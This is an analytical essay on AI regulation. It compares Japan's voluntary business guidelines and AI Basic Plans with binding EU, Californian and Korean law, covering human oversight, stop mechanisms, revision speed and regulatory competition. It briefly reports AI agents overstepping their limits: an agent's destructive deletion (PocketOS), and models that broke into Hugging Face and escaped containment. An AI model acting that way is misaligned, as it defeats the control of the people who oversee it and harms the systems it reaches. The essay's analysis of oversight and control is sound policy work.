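People may also blame the wrong person when oversight fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. If a recruiter had four seconds for each decision, the fault lies mainly with whoever designed the job. Article 26 partly guards against this by placing its duties on the deployer rather than the individual overseer.

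### The same weakness in guidance

None of this evidence favours guidance over law, because Japan's and India's guidelines also rely on people to step in. A recruiter in Osaka who follows Japan's guidelines uses the same kind of screen as one in Hamburg who will have to obey Article 14, and is just as likely to approve a bad recommendation.

The experiments mostly count against any rule, binding or not, that treats the presence of a person as proof of oversight. A better rule would require companies to measure what their overseers catch. Airport security does this by inserting pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage and counting how many the screeners spot. An employer could add known bad recommendations to a hiring tool's output, and a software company could have its agent request a dangerous but simulated deletion. If the overseer caught 12 out of 40, the company would know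 that its overseer misses 70% of such errors. A ministry could recommend such tests now, but the companies whose overseers miss the most would have the most reason to skip them or withhold the results.

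## Whether guidance adapts faster than law

Ministries can revise guidance without a vote in parliament, so it should keep up with AI better than a statute can. Japanese officials gave this as one of their main reasons for choosing guidance, and they published and revised theirs before most of the EU's AI Act applied. But they now revise it once a year, which is slow compared with the technology, and there is little evidence that frontier developers changed anything in response.

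### Two timelines

The dates for the business guidelines come from 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026), a news report on plans for the next version.

| Date | Japan | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | | Commission proposes the AI Act |
| December 2023 | | Parliament and member states agree on the main terms |
| April 2024 | AI Guidelines for Business, version 1.0 | |
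| August 2024 | | Act enters into force |
| November 2024 | Version 1.01 | |
| March 2025 | Version 1.1 | |
| August 2025 | | Duties for general-purpose models apply |
| December 2025 | First AI Basic Plan | |
| March 2026 | Version 1.2 | |
| July 2026 | Second AI Basic Plan | |
| August 2026 | | Commission can enforce the duties for general-purpose models |
| March 2027 | Next version planned | |
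| December 2027 | | Article 14 applies to listed high-risk uses |

The EU took more than three years to bring its proposed law into force, and more than five to gain the power to fine a frontier developer under it. Some of that time was useful, because the 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models and legislators added them after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. If they had finished a year earlier, they would have had to reopen the law almost immediately.

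The table overstates Japan's advantage, though, because it compares revising an existing text with making a new law. Even version 1.0 drew on three older guidelines from the ministries. The EU was much quicker when it only had to amend its Act. The amendment that postponed the high-risk rules took about eight months from proposal to law. The code of practice for general-purpose models took about ten months to draft. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. None of these took longer than Japan's current revision cycle.

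That cycle has also slowed. The first two revisions of the business guidelines came after seven months and four months, and the next came after a year. In the 2025 fiscal year, the communications ministry's secretariat skipped the interim update and saved all the changes for March.

The EU's 2021 proposal already required a "stop" button or similar procedure for high-risk systems. Japan's ministries don't plan to set out who should do what to stop an agent until March 2027, six years later. But European companies still don't have to obey the stop requirement, so the EU's text, though better, has given it no direct protection so far.

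### How far AI moves in a year

The evaluator METR measures AI progress with a "time horizon". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, run the model on the same tasks, and estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. A model with a 27-hour horizon has roughly even odds of completing a job that would take a skilled person 27 hours, though the model may finish much sooner.

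Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Over a 12-month revision cycle, the horizon therefore grows by a factor of

2^(12 ÷ 3.6) = 2^3.33 ≈ 10

The guidance gets even older than this suggests, because the ministries began work on the next version in October 2026 for publication in March 2027. If they replace that version a year later, the evidence they started from will be 17 months old, and the horizon will have grown about 26-fold in that time.

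The best models had a horizon of about an hour when Japan published version 1.1, and up to 27 hours by November 2026. METR added harder tasks in between, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

The estimates are also rough. In January, METR (2026) reported that the upper bound for one leading model was 2.3 times the central estimate, and that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. It originally estimated a doubling every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or growth of about 3.3 times a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

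The time horizon measure doesn't cover everything either. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model with ten times the time horizon also isn't necessarily ten times harder to stop.

Supervision changes when agents take on longer tasks. Suppose a company lets its agent work unattended on jobs that would take a person three hours, and someone checks the result at the end. A year later, the company gives it 30-hour jobs. If the number of actions grows in proportion to the length of the job, the agent now takes ten times as many between checks. The same advice to "review the agent's work when it finishes" would then be much less protective.

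Officials would have to publish a new version every 3.6 months to keep the growth between revisions to a factor of two. Neither ministries nor parliaments are likely to manage that, and companies would struggle to keep up if they did. Requirements that don't depend on how capable the model is make more sense. For example, a company should be able to revoke an agent's passwords whether the agent works for one hour or 27. A rule that a person must approve every action, however, will become outdated whether it is in a guideline or a statute.

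### What the ministries revised

Version 1.2 was the first to define AI agents. According to the two ministries' summary of the changes, it also warned that agents may act in ways people didn't intend and may be harder to control. It advised companies to build in human judgement, limit agents' permissions and check their activity logs regularly. Most of this is in the appendix. The ministries covered "agentic AI", their term for a further stage of the technology, only in a footnote and a brief warning, and planned to say more in later years.

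Developers began selling agents that could write code or operate a computer in early 2025. The basic advice came about a year later, on March 31, 2026. The PocketOS deletion happened the following month.

In October the secretariat judged its own work on agents too basic and poorly organised, as 日本時事新聞 reported. It proposed a much better version, which divides each job between the developer, the provider that builds a service on the model, and the business that uses it:

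| Task | Developer | Provider | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting permissions | Restrict the data the model draws on | Give the agent as little access to tools as possible | Check regularly that it hasn't exceeded its permissions |
| Stopping abnormal behaviour | Build in a circuit breaker | Monitor the whole service | Settle in advance how to stop it |
| Human approval | Design the model to work with it | Supply approval requests | Decide who approves what |

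This would show each business which of these jobs was its own, which was hard to tell from version 1.2. The secretariat stressed that the table was only a basis for discussion. If it is kept, companies will have this advice about two years after they could first buy the agents.

The AI Basic Plan, which sets the government's own priorities, changed faster. The cabinet adopted the first plan on December 23, 2025, and replaced it less than seven months later, on July 14, 2026. According to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, the government had published a draft in June because AI was advancing so quickly, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. In *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), the government put agents at the centre of its strategy and warned of large-scale failures caused by chains of malfunctions. It also promised to strengthen the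 AI safety institute and keep reviewing the AI Promotion Act.

This is a good example of quick adaptation, since the government had expected to revise the plan only about once a year. But the plan sets out tasks for ministries and very little for developers to do. Its most important effect on developers may come from its instruction that officials review the law.

### Whether companies changed anything

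Updating guidelines quickly helps only if companies change their practices in response. The communications ministry surveyed members of five industry associations in October and November 2025 and received 120 responses from 112 companies. Of the respondents, 81% knew of the business guidelines and 46% had used them in their work, up from 79% and 40% the year before.

The rise in use may not be real. The earlier survey had only 80 responses, from three associations. For the later survey, the ministry added two more, one of which exists to promote AI governance. Even if both surveys had covered the same associations, chance could easily have produced a six-point difference in samples this small.

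Some respondents did say they had responded to the guidelines as officials hope. One company wrote that it reviews its internal checklist and the way it manages AI each time the ministries revise the guidelines. Others had used them to write an AI policy or train staff. According to 日本時事新聞, an association of cloud providers also drew on government policy, mainly the guidelines, to create a certification scheme in 2026. Under the scheme, an outside body checks whether a service discloses facts such as which model it uses.

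But the survey provides little evidence about frontier developers or human oversight. Only ten responses came from AI developers. Asked to pick up to five priorities, 67 respondents chose security and 18 chose human involvement in decisions. The ministry also ran the survey before it published the advice on agents, so the results can't show whether anyone followed that advice. A larger survey began in October 2026.

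Frequent revision also burdens readers. A small company that has just worked out version 1.1 of the guidelines may not have time to find out what changed in 1.2. Companies and advisers complained to the ministry that the guidelines were too long, too abstract and hard to search. One pointed out that nothing compels companies to follow them and suggested rewarding those that do. The ministries are now trying to shorten the introduction and move the case studies into a separate volume.

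Binding law can affect companies before it applies. The Future of Life Institute found that several American developers published or expanded their safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Companies have a stronger reason to read the rules when fines become possible on a set date than when voluntary guidance is revised.

### Thirty days to a bill outline

Japan has supplied a strong counterexample to the claim that law must be slow. The Cabinet Office's working group first met on October 28, 2026, and the government outlined a bill with penalties 30 days later, on November 27. The ministries' panel began work on the next business guidelines on October 30 and won't publish them until March.

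However, the government still has to turn the outline into a finished bill, and the Diet has to pass it. The AI Promotion Act took about six months from its submission in February 2025 to full effect. If the new bill is submitted early in 2027 and moves at the same speed, it could take effect that summer or autumn, a few months after the guidelines.

The group was also quick because it was amending an existing Act and could borrow from California and the EU. It also left some of the hardest questions open, including how capable a model must be for the law to cover it. Officials will need more time to answer those.

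Still, the month shows that political will matters at least as much as the type of instrument. Japan's government spent 2024 and early 2025 deciding against penalties. Once it wanted them, it drafted an outline in no more time than it takes to prepare a few committee meetings.

### Laws that can change without starting again

The simplest way for legislators to keep a law current is to put a broad duty in the statute and leave the detail to codes and technical standards. The EU did this for general-purpose models, so drafters can rewrite the code of practice without reopening the Act. This works only if someone writes the detail on time, which Europe's standards bodies have failed to do for Article 14.

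Law can adapt faster than any guideline when it combines a broad duty with investigative powers. In August 2026, a month after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the European Commission asked companies about containment. It could do this under the duty they already had, without a new rule about escaping from test environments. The power to ask questions doesn't go out of date when models improve, and neither would a power to order a halt.

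Legislators can also let an executive body change parts of the law. In the EU, for example, the Commission can move the 10^25 computing threshold through a delegated act. The European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, and they can extend that period by another three. By METR's estimate, AI time horizons would nearly double in three months and more than triple in six, but passing a new statute would usually take far longer.

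The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, which helps as training becomes more efficient. California's SB 53 is less flexible, because a state department can recommend new definitions each year but only the legislature can adopt them.

The Commission may use its delegated powers to add uses to the Act's high-risk list, but only within areas already on it, and ordinary software maintenance isn't one of them. If officials decided that every coding agent needed the stop function in Article 14, they would probably have to ask legislators to amend the Act.

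A review clause can require a law to be re-examined on a fixed date. The EU Act, as adopted, requires the Commission to consider each year whether the high-risk list needs changing. Japan's AI Promotion Act calls for a review but sets no date. A review can end with no change, so a legislature that wants more pressure can make a provision expire unless legislators vote to renew it. That would be risky for a shutdown duty, which could lapse because the legislature was too busy to vote.

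### What companies and parliaments give up

A law becomes harder to plan around as it becomes easier to change. Suppose a developer designs a training run of 8 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU threshold, and the Commission lowers the threshold to 5 × 10^24 before the run ends. The developer now has to evaluate the model for systemic risk, report serious incidents and prepare for a possible fine, none of which it had budgeted for. A one-year transition period would solve this problem, but the time horizon of the best models could grow tenfold during that year.

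Guidance creates less of this uncertainty because a company can ignore a revision it doesn't like, but that also makes quick revisions less valuable.

Parliaments also lose some control. The European Parliament can reject a delegated act but can't amend it, so members who like only half of a change must accept or reject all of it. Flexible rules can also become weaker as quickly as they become stricter. An official with the power to lower a threshold after an accident can usually raise it after a year of lobbying, with less public attention than a vote would attract.

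Parliament has even less control over Japan's guidelines. The communications ministry's panel has 32 members, including employees of Google, Microsoft's Japanese arm, SoftBank, Fujitsu and NEC, as well as academics, lawyers and people from consumer groups. The ministry restricted two drafts to members, one on the risks of AI and one revising the opening part of the guidelines. This matters little while companies can disregard the guidelines, but it will matter more if the new bill passes. Officials will probably start from the guidelines when deciding what to recommend to a developer, and they will be able to turn a recommendation into an order.

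## Whether binding rules cost innovation and drive companies elsewhere

Japanese officials preferred guidance partly because they could revise it quickly and partly because they thought penalties would make companies hold back. Company leaders elsewhere make similar complaints about binding AI rules, but they often mix three claims that need different evidence. The first is that binding rules slow innovation because companies spend time and money on compliance or drop a product. The second is that companies and investors leave strict countries for lenient ones. The third is that governments loosen their rules one after another to prevent this, until every country has weaker rules than it wants.

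Binding rules could raise costs, drive companies elsewhere, or make governments fear that companies will leave, and any of these could happen without the others. A rule might make hiring tools more expensive everywhere without causing any laboratory to move. A government might also weaken a law because it feared companies would leave, even if none had planned to.

### When countries undercut each other

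In regulatory competition, countries adjust their rules to attract or keep companies and investment. An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Countries A and B each have an AI industry worth $10 billion a year, and each chooses strict or light rules. A country's strict rules cost its own companies $1 billion but prevent accidents that would have cost each country $3 billion, since a stray AI agent can damage computers in both countries. If only one country is strict, $4 billion of its industry moves to the other.

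The table gives the yearly result for each country in billions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B chooses strict rules | B chooses light rules |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses strict rules | 15, 15 | 8, 17 |
| A chooses light rules | 17, 8 | 10, 10 |

When both are strict, each gets 10 − 1 + 3 + 3 = 15. When only A is strict, A gets 10 − 1 + 3 − 4 = 8, and B gets 10 + 3 + 4 = 17.

A gains $2 billion by choosing light rules, whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both choose light rules and get $10 billion each, although each would get $15 billion if neither did. Competing developers can undercut each other's safeguards in the same way.

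The result depends on how much industry moves. A country's own strict rules save it $3 billion in accidents and cost it $1 billion in compliance, so they hurt it only if it loses more than $2 billion of industry. If only $1 billion moved, country A would get $11 billion with strict rules instead of $10 billion with lenient ones if country B was lenient, and $15 billion instead of $14 billion if B was strict. Both countries would then choose strict rules without a treaty.

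### When a large market's rules spread

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, described how EU rules can spread abroad instead of driving companies away, and called this the Brussels effect. Companies that want to sell in the EU follow its rules, and often apply them worldwide because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025) reports that researchers think the EU's AI Act might spread this way.

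Bradford thinks companies follow one market's rules worldwide when that market is large and has strict rules and a regulator able to enforce them. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily move, such as sales to European consumers, and companies must find it impractical to make separate versions of their products for other markets.

The point about sales matters most for the example above because a developer that moves its laboratory from Paris to Dubai still has to obey a duty if the duty applies to anyone who sells in Europe. The developer gains nothing by moving, so the $4 billion stays where it is.

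Frontier AI only partly meets the condition that separate versions for different markets be impractical. Safety training changes the model itself, and a developer would be unlikely to train a second, less careful model for Asia. Sorting users by country can also be hard, as Anthropic found when the US government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals. But a developer could include a stop button only in its European product, because the button is part of the software around the model. It can also send incident reports only to Brussels.

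A developer may also decide not to sell in Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld an image-and-text model from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Its main concern was data protection law. Researchers have also had their best chance to measure how a strict EU rule affects innovation by studying that law.

### Apps and start-ups after the EU's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. It restricts what companies may do with personal data, covers foreign companies with users in the EU, and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover.

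Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store. In the quarters after it took effect, the number of new apps fell by half. Using a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to release them, they estimated that the GDPR lowered both the use of apps and their value to consumers by about a third in the long run.

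Those losses are large, but this calculation leaves out some benefits of the law. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* reports that the remaining apps became less intrusive.

The study may also have overestimated how many apps the GDPR removed. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) thought it probably did, because it had no control group of similar apps that the law didn't affect. If Google was clearing out old or low-quality apps in the same months, for instance, the study would have counted those removals as an effect of the law.

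*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compares venture capital deals for young technology companies in the EU and the US before and after GDPR took effect in May 2018. Relative to the US, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% and the average deal shrank by 39.6%. The comparison with the US makes this better evidence that a strict rule can drive investment away. But the data cover only the first few months under GDPR, when investors were least sure how regulators would apply it, and anything else that favoured American start-ups that summer would also have widened the gap.

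These results carry over poorly to frontier developers. An app that earns €1,500 a year will disappear if compliance costs €2,000, and the Play Store had many small apps. By contrast, California's frontier law covers about five to eight companies, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. Each has more than $500 million in annual revenue and would not give up a frontier model over a few thousand euros.

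The studies are more relevant to start-ups that build products on frontier models. A five-person firm selling a hiring tool in Europe is much more like an app maker, and it will have to meet the EU's high-risk rules, including Article 14 on human oversight. If those rules are expensive to meet, some of these firms will probably close or never start.

### What it costs to comply with the AI Act

Estimates of the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act vary widely. In 2021 the European Commission put the maximum at around €10,000 for a company that already follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. In 2024 Germany's statistical office estimated about $600,000 to set up a high-risk system and another $100,000 a year, according to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*. The German setup estimate is roughly fifty times the Commission's €10,000 maximum.

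*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) still cites a 2021 estimate that compliance could make up 17% of the cost of an AI system. That figure was a ceiling for high-risk systems whose makers had met none of the requirements beforehand, and most AI systems aren't high-risk.

The Commission has since become less confident. A staff paper from November 2025, published by the Council of the EU, admits that there are "no reliable calculations" of what the Act costs businesses, because most of it didn't yet apply. The staff surveyed companies that had promised to follow parts of the Act early, and 44 responded. They asked how much costs would rise if the technical standards weren't ready. A fifth of respondents to that question expected an increase of at least 80%, while 13% expected 50–80% and 27% expected 20–50%. The rest gave no figure. From this the staff estimated an average increase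 of 34%, and applied it to their older estimate of total yearly costs:

34% × (€100 million compliance + €100 million verification) = €68 million

34% × (€500 million compliance + €100 million verification) = €204 million

The Commission's 34% estimate is unreliable. It matches the average produced by using 80% for the top group and the midpoint for each of the other two, and counting the 40% who gave no figure as expecting no increase. Leaving them out would raise the average to about 57%, so the Commission may have understated the cost of missing standards. However, companies that want a delay have a reason to give high figures, and the percentages suggest that only 15 or 30 companies answered this question.

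None of these estimates covers the duties on frontier models. The EU's code of practice for those models gives no cost estimate, and states only that assessing and reducing systemic risk deserves "significant investment of time and resources". For scale, *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that training programmes for 2026's frontier models cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, and cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. If a developer spends $500 million on training, even $30 million a year on containment and a tested stop mechanism adds only 6%, which is noticeable but a poor reason to abandon the model.

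Delay could cost much more. A developer that earns $5 billion a year from a model would lose about $580 million in sales if a rule delayed its release by six weeks. That potential loss is a good argument against making developers wait for an official licence. But the frontier AI laws in the EU, California and New York don't require one, so a delay would usually mean the developer had found a risk it still had to reduce.

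### Whether investors and laboratories have left

Executives have warned in open letters that the AI Act could lead companies to leave the EU, according to *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025). These executives want lighter rules, and they can give such warnings without committing to leave.

Investment figures are consistent with the worry that binding rules drive companies elsewhere, but they don't confirm it. By 2025, AI venture investment in the EU's 27 member countries had not climbed back above its 2021 level, according to *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026). But interest rates were unusually low in 2021, and the Commission had only proposed the AI Act that April. Very large deals made up about 73% of the value of AI investment worldwide, so one or two can change a region's total. Europe was also behind the United States in venture capital long before anyone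 drafted an AI law.

OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their headquarters in San Francisco since California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but this is weak evidence that binding rules don't drive companies away. The law requires little of them, and the researchers they want to hire live nearby. A developer would also gain little from leaving, since New York's similar law would still cover any frontier model it offered in that state, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) confirms.

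### The Digital Omnibus

The best evidence that governments loosen rules under competitive pressure is the Digital Omnibus on AI, the amendment that postponed much of the EU's AI Act in July 2026.

Governments and companies had both asked for a delay. Poland suggested a pause at a meeting of ministers in June 2025, and the Czech Republic wanted at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. In July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Siemens and the French AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year "clock-stop", according to Euronews (2025). They wanted it to cover general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. In their letter, they argued that a postponement would send investors "a strong signal" that Europe took competitiveness seriously, Silicon Canals reported.

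The Commission refused at first, but four months later, on November 19, it proposed postponing the high-risk rules. It argued mainly that the technical standards were late and that many countries had not yet set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. In one of its consultations, 77.5% of companies developing AI had named the timetable for high-risk systems as their main difficulty.

Consumer groups and other campaigners objected, and some warned that a delay would discourage companies from investing in compliance. That is a fair point, because a company that prepared on time gained nothing over one that waited. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, the Commission did no separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. It estimated that the changes would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative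 costs, more than half of it from dropping a duty to train staff about AI. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) called the estimates one-sided because other effects could outweigh the savings.

The European Commission wanted the rules to start once standards were ready, or by a final deadline if they were not. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates so that companies would know when they had to comply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) contains the final version, which took effect on July 27.

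| Rule | Before the Omnibus | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed areas such as hiring, including Article 14 | Apply from August 2, 2026 | Apply from December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | Apply from August 2, 2027 | Apply from August 2, 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | Applies from August 2, 2026 | Applies from December 2, 2026 |
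| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it |
| AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | No specific ban | Banned |
| General-purpose models | Duties in force, fines from August 2, 2026 | No delay |

The delay is longer in practice for some products. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling that system afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A firm could start selling a hiring tool with no proper stop function in November 2027 and still be selling it in 2029. Most AI products change too often for this exemption to last, but it gives companies a reason to leave an old design unchanged.

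The Omnibus is mixed evidence for regulatory competition. Competitiveness was clearly one motive. The Commission was following a 2024 report by former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi that blamed heavy regulation for holding back European companies. But missing standards would have been a good reason to delay even if no company could move abroad.

The EU also kept the duties on general-purpose models, which Mistral and the other companies had asked it to pause. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the Omnibus neither suspended nor deferred them. Six days after the Omnibus took effect, the Commission gained the power to fine frontier developers. The Omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office sole authority over most AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. If the EU were simply giving way to the companies most able to leave, it would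 probably have paused the duties and weakened enforcement.

In another part of the November 2025 package, the Commission did propose deleting a shutdown duty, the EU Data Act's rule that some smart contracts must have a safe way to be stopped. Smart contracts are programs that carry out an agreement automatically on a blockchain. According to the staff paper published by the Council of the EU, blockchain developers considered the rule one of the hardest to meet because it conflicts with how public blockchains work. Nobody controls every copy of a public blockchain, much as nobody can recall every copy of an open-weight model. A stop requirement for AI could face the same demand for repeal if it covers systems that no single company can halt.

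### South Korea's small fines

South Korea passed a binding law, the AI Basic Act, without waiting for its neighbours. It took effect on January 22, 2026. Companies that supply "high-impact" AI, for uses such as medical devices and loan decisions, must arrange for people to manage and supervise it. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must assess and reduce risks, and have a system for responding to safety incidents.

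South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about every half a minute. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. South Korea therefore seems to have kept the legal duty but used light penalties to compete for companies. This protects start-ups from being ruined by a mistake, but a fine this small can't deter a frontier developer.

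OpenAI opened an office in Seoul in September 2025, about nine months after South Korea's parliament passed its AI law. A binding law therefore doesn't necessarily keep frontier developers away, although this one was unlikely to because its fines are so small. It is too early to measure the effect on Korean start-ups, because companies have not yet been through a year in which they could be fined.

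### Japan lagged without a binding AI law

Japan's experience suggests that binding rules are not the main obstacle to innovation. Japan had only guidelines for years, but in the summary of its 2025 interim report, the government acknowledged complaints that the country was behind others in both developing and using AI. People in China were far more likely than people in Japan to have used generative AI, although China has had binding rules for public generative AI services since August 2023.

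The lack of penalties clearly wasn't enough to make Japanese companies adopt AI. The same summary mentioned widespread public anxiety about AI, which lighter rules may do nothing to reduce. But none of this shows that binding rules are harmless. Japan might have been even further behind with them, and China has advantages unrelated to regulation.

Some of Japan's legal restrictions on AI concerned data. On July 10, 2026, the Diet revised the privacy law to let companies collect and share personal data for AI development without people's consent, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026). The exemption includes medical histories and criminal records. The revision is meant to make Japan more competitive in AI and should take effect within two years.

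The same revision created a penalty for companies that illegally obtain or use personal data, equal to the profit they made from it. The penalty applies only to serious cases affecting more than 1,000 people, because businesses worried that a broader one would discourage lawful uses. A penalty that only takes away the profit deters little unless officials catch nearly every offender.

Japan's government later planned to review more than 16,000 laws and other rules to make AI easier to use, according to *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* (Ziegler, 2026). By then it had also outlined penalties for providers of advanced AI. These policies are compatible because a consent rule affects every company that wants to train a model on personal data, while a duty to control frontier models affects a handful of developers. A government can compete for investment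 by removing broad obstacles such as consent rules and still be strict about dangerous models.

### Rules that reach foreign developers

Most frontier models that people use in Japan and India come from American or Chinese companies. A duty that applied only to developers based in Japan would miss nearly all of them.

Badly drawn rules can drive companies abroad, as critics of regulation predict. If Japan required only domestic developers to maintain a tested stop mechanism, at a cost of $5 million a year, a Japanese developer with $50 million in revenue would spend a tenth of it on the requirement. An American competitor with $500 million in Japanese sales would pay nothing, and the agents running on its model in Japanese offices would be no safer. The Japanese developer would also have a good reason to move abroad and sell to Japan from there.

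The solution is to make the duty a condition of selling in the country. The EU does this by applying its Act to providers anywhere in the world that put AI on the European market, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* explains. The American developer would then spend 1% of its Japanese revenue on the stop mechanism. The smaller Japanese developer would still spend 10%, but a revenue threshold like California's could exempt it. Such a threshold leaves a gap, though, if a small company trains a very capable model.

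South Korea also requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative, which makes it easier for officials to deliver orders. But a developer with no assets in the country could still refuse to pay a fine.

A country has less power over developers that can afford to leave. If the American developer made only $3 million a year in profit from a small market, a $5 million duty would give it a reason to withdraw. India has a huge number of users, but if most use free versions, a developer would lose little immediate revenue by leaving. It would probably still hesitate to leave so many future customers to a rival.

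Smaller markets can reduce the risk of driving developers away by asking for work that developers already do elsewhere. A developer that has tested its models and written a risk report for the European Commission could give the same documents to officials in Japan or India at almost no extra cost. Neither government would need a market as large as Europe's to get them. But the European duties don't expressly include a tested stop mechanism, so a country that wanted one would have to bargain for it with access to its own market.
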